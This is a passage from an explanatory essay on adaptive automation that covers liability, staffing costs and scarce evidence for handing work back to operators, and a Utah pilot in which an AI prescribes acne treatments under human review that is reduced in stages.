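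Suppose an adaptive system classifies an air traffic controller as drowsy and hands back six aircraft, and two of them then come too close. The controller may have made the mistake, but a threshold set by an engineer determined when the handover happened. The threshold could also be questioned if the system had classified the controller as alert and kept the aircraft, and a conflict was then missed. A company avoids much of this dispute over responsibility if it lets the operator choose when to switch control.

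CODA's designers gave controllers a veto and kept the assistant away from the task of separating aircraft. This makes the system easier to accept, but it also removes the work that would best keep a controller in practice. Liability is a plausible reason for such caution, but the case for it rests on inference rather than on documented examples of companies abandoning adaptive systems for fear of being sued.

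### Paying people to do automated work

Companies often automate to employ fewer people. O'Hara and Higgins quote a 2012 estimate that labour makes up well over half of a nuclear plant's operating and maintenance costs. NuScale's plan to run 12 reactors with six operators depended on a high degree of automation. If adaptive automation regularly returned work to the operators, the company might need more of them.

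A small calculation with invented numbers suggests that the savings would shrink but not vanish. Suppose that a controller can handle 10 flights by hand or supervise 20 automated ones, and that a centre has 600 flights at once. It needs 60 controllers without automation and 30 with it. If each controller spends a fifth of the time working by hand, average capacity is

0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 18 flights.

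The centre then needs 600/18, or 34 controllers after rounding up. It still saves 26 of the 30 posts.

This assumes that periods of manual work are spread evenly across the staff, which a timetable can arrange but a trigger based on attention cannot guarantee. If half of the controllers lost concentration after lunch and those controllers all got manual work at once, the centre's capacity would fall to 450 flights with 30 controllers and 510 with 34. The problem is smaller at night, when attention is likely to flag but traffic is light. Cost is therefore a better reason to schedule manual work, as NuScale planned, than to have none.

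### Little proof to show a buyer

Le Blanc and Oxstrand called in 2014 for experiments on whether adaptive automation helps people notice failures and resume manual control. Six years later, O'Hara and Higgins knew of only one direct test of failure detection. In the studies Saghafian and colleagues reviewed, performance tended to be better when the machine made the changes to the automation, while awareness and trust tended to be higher when the operator did. One of those studies, by Chen and colleagues (2017), found that neither arrangement both maximised performance and maintained awareness.

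Evidence is scarce partly because companies are unlikely to install a system without proof that it works, and researchers cannot study long-term use of a system that nobody has installed. O'Hara and Higgins recommend demonstration systems to address this, but starting with a simulator would be cheaper. Experimenters could have professional crews return over several months, some with periods of manual control and some without, and then make the automation fail.

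Weak evidence has not kept other automation off the market, though. Carmakers sold partial automation widely without good evidence that it prevented crashes, but their customers could feel the relief on the first long drive. Adaptive automation interrupts the operator on every shift, and its benefit may be a single fault caught years later. Even then, nobody can be sure that the operator caught it because of the periods of manual control. This makes adaptive automation hard to sell even where it would be worth having.

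### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Regulators have approved one way of changing human involvement in a medical pilot that began in October 2026. Utah lets an AI from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, October 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

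| Patients | What a doctor does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

The rule avoids most of the difficulties that have held back adaptive automation. It needs no sensors, anyone can check whether the company is following it, and doctors know what their job is at each stage. It also reduces paid human work as the pilot grows.

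But the doctors' involvement falls at the 101st patient whether they have been reading every case closely or approving them out of habit. The stages also only reduce human work, so they do nothing to re-engage a reviewer who has stopped looking.

A clean record may not show whether a doctor is checking the AI's prescriptions. If 1% of the prescriptions were wrong and the errors were independent, there would be about a 37% chance that the first 100 contained no errors. A doctor who had approved all 100 unread would then have the same record as one who had checked each carefully.
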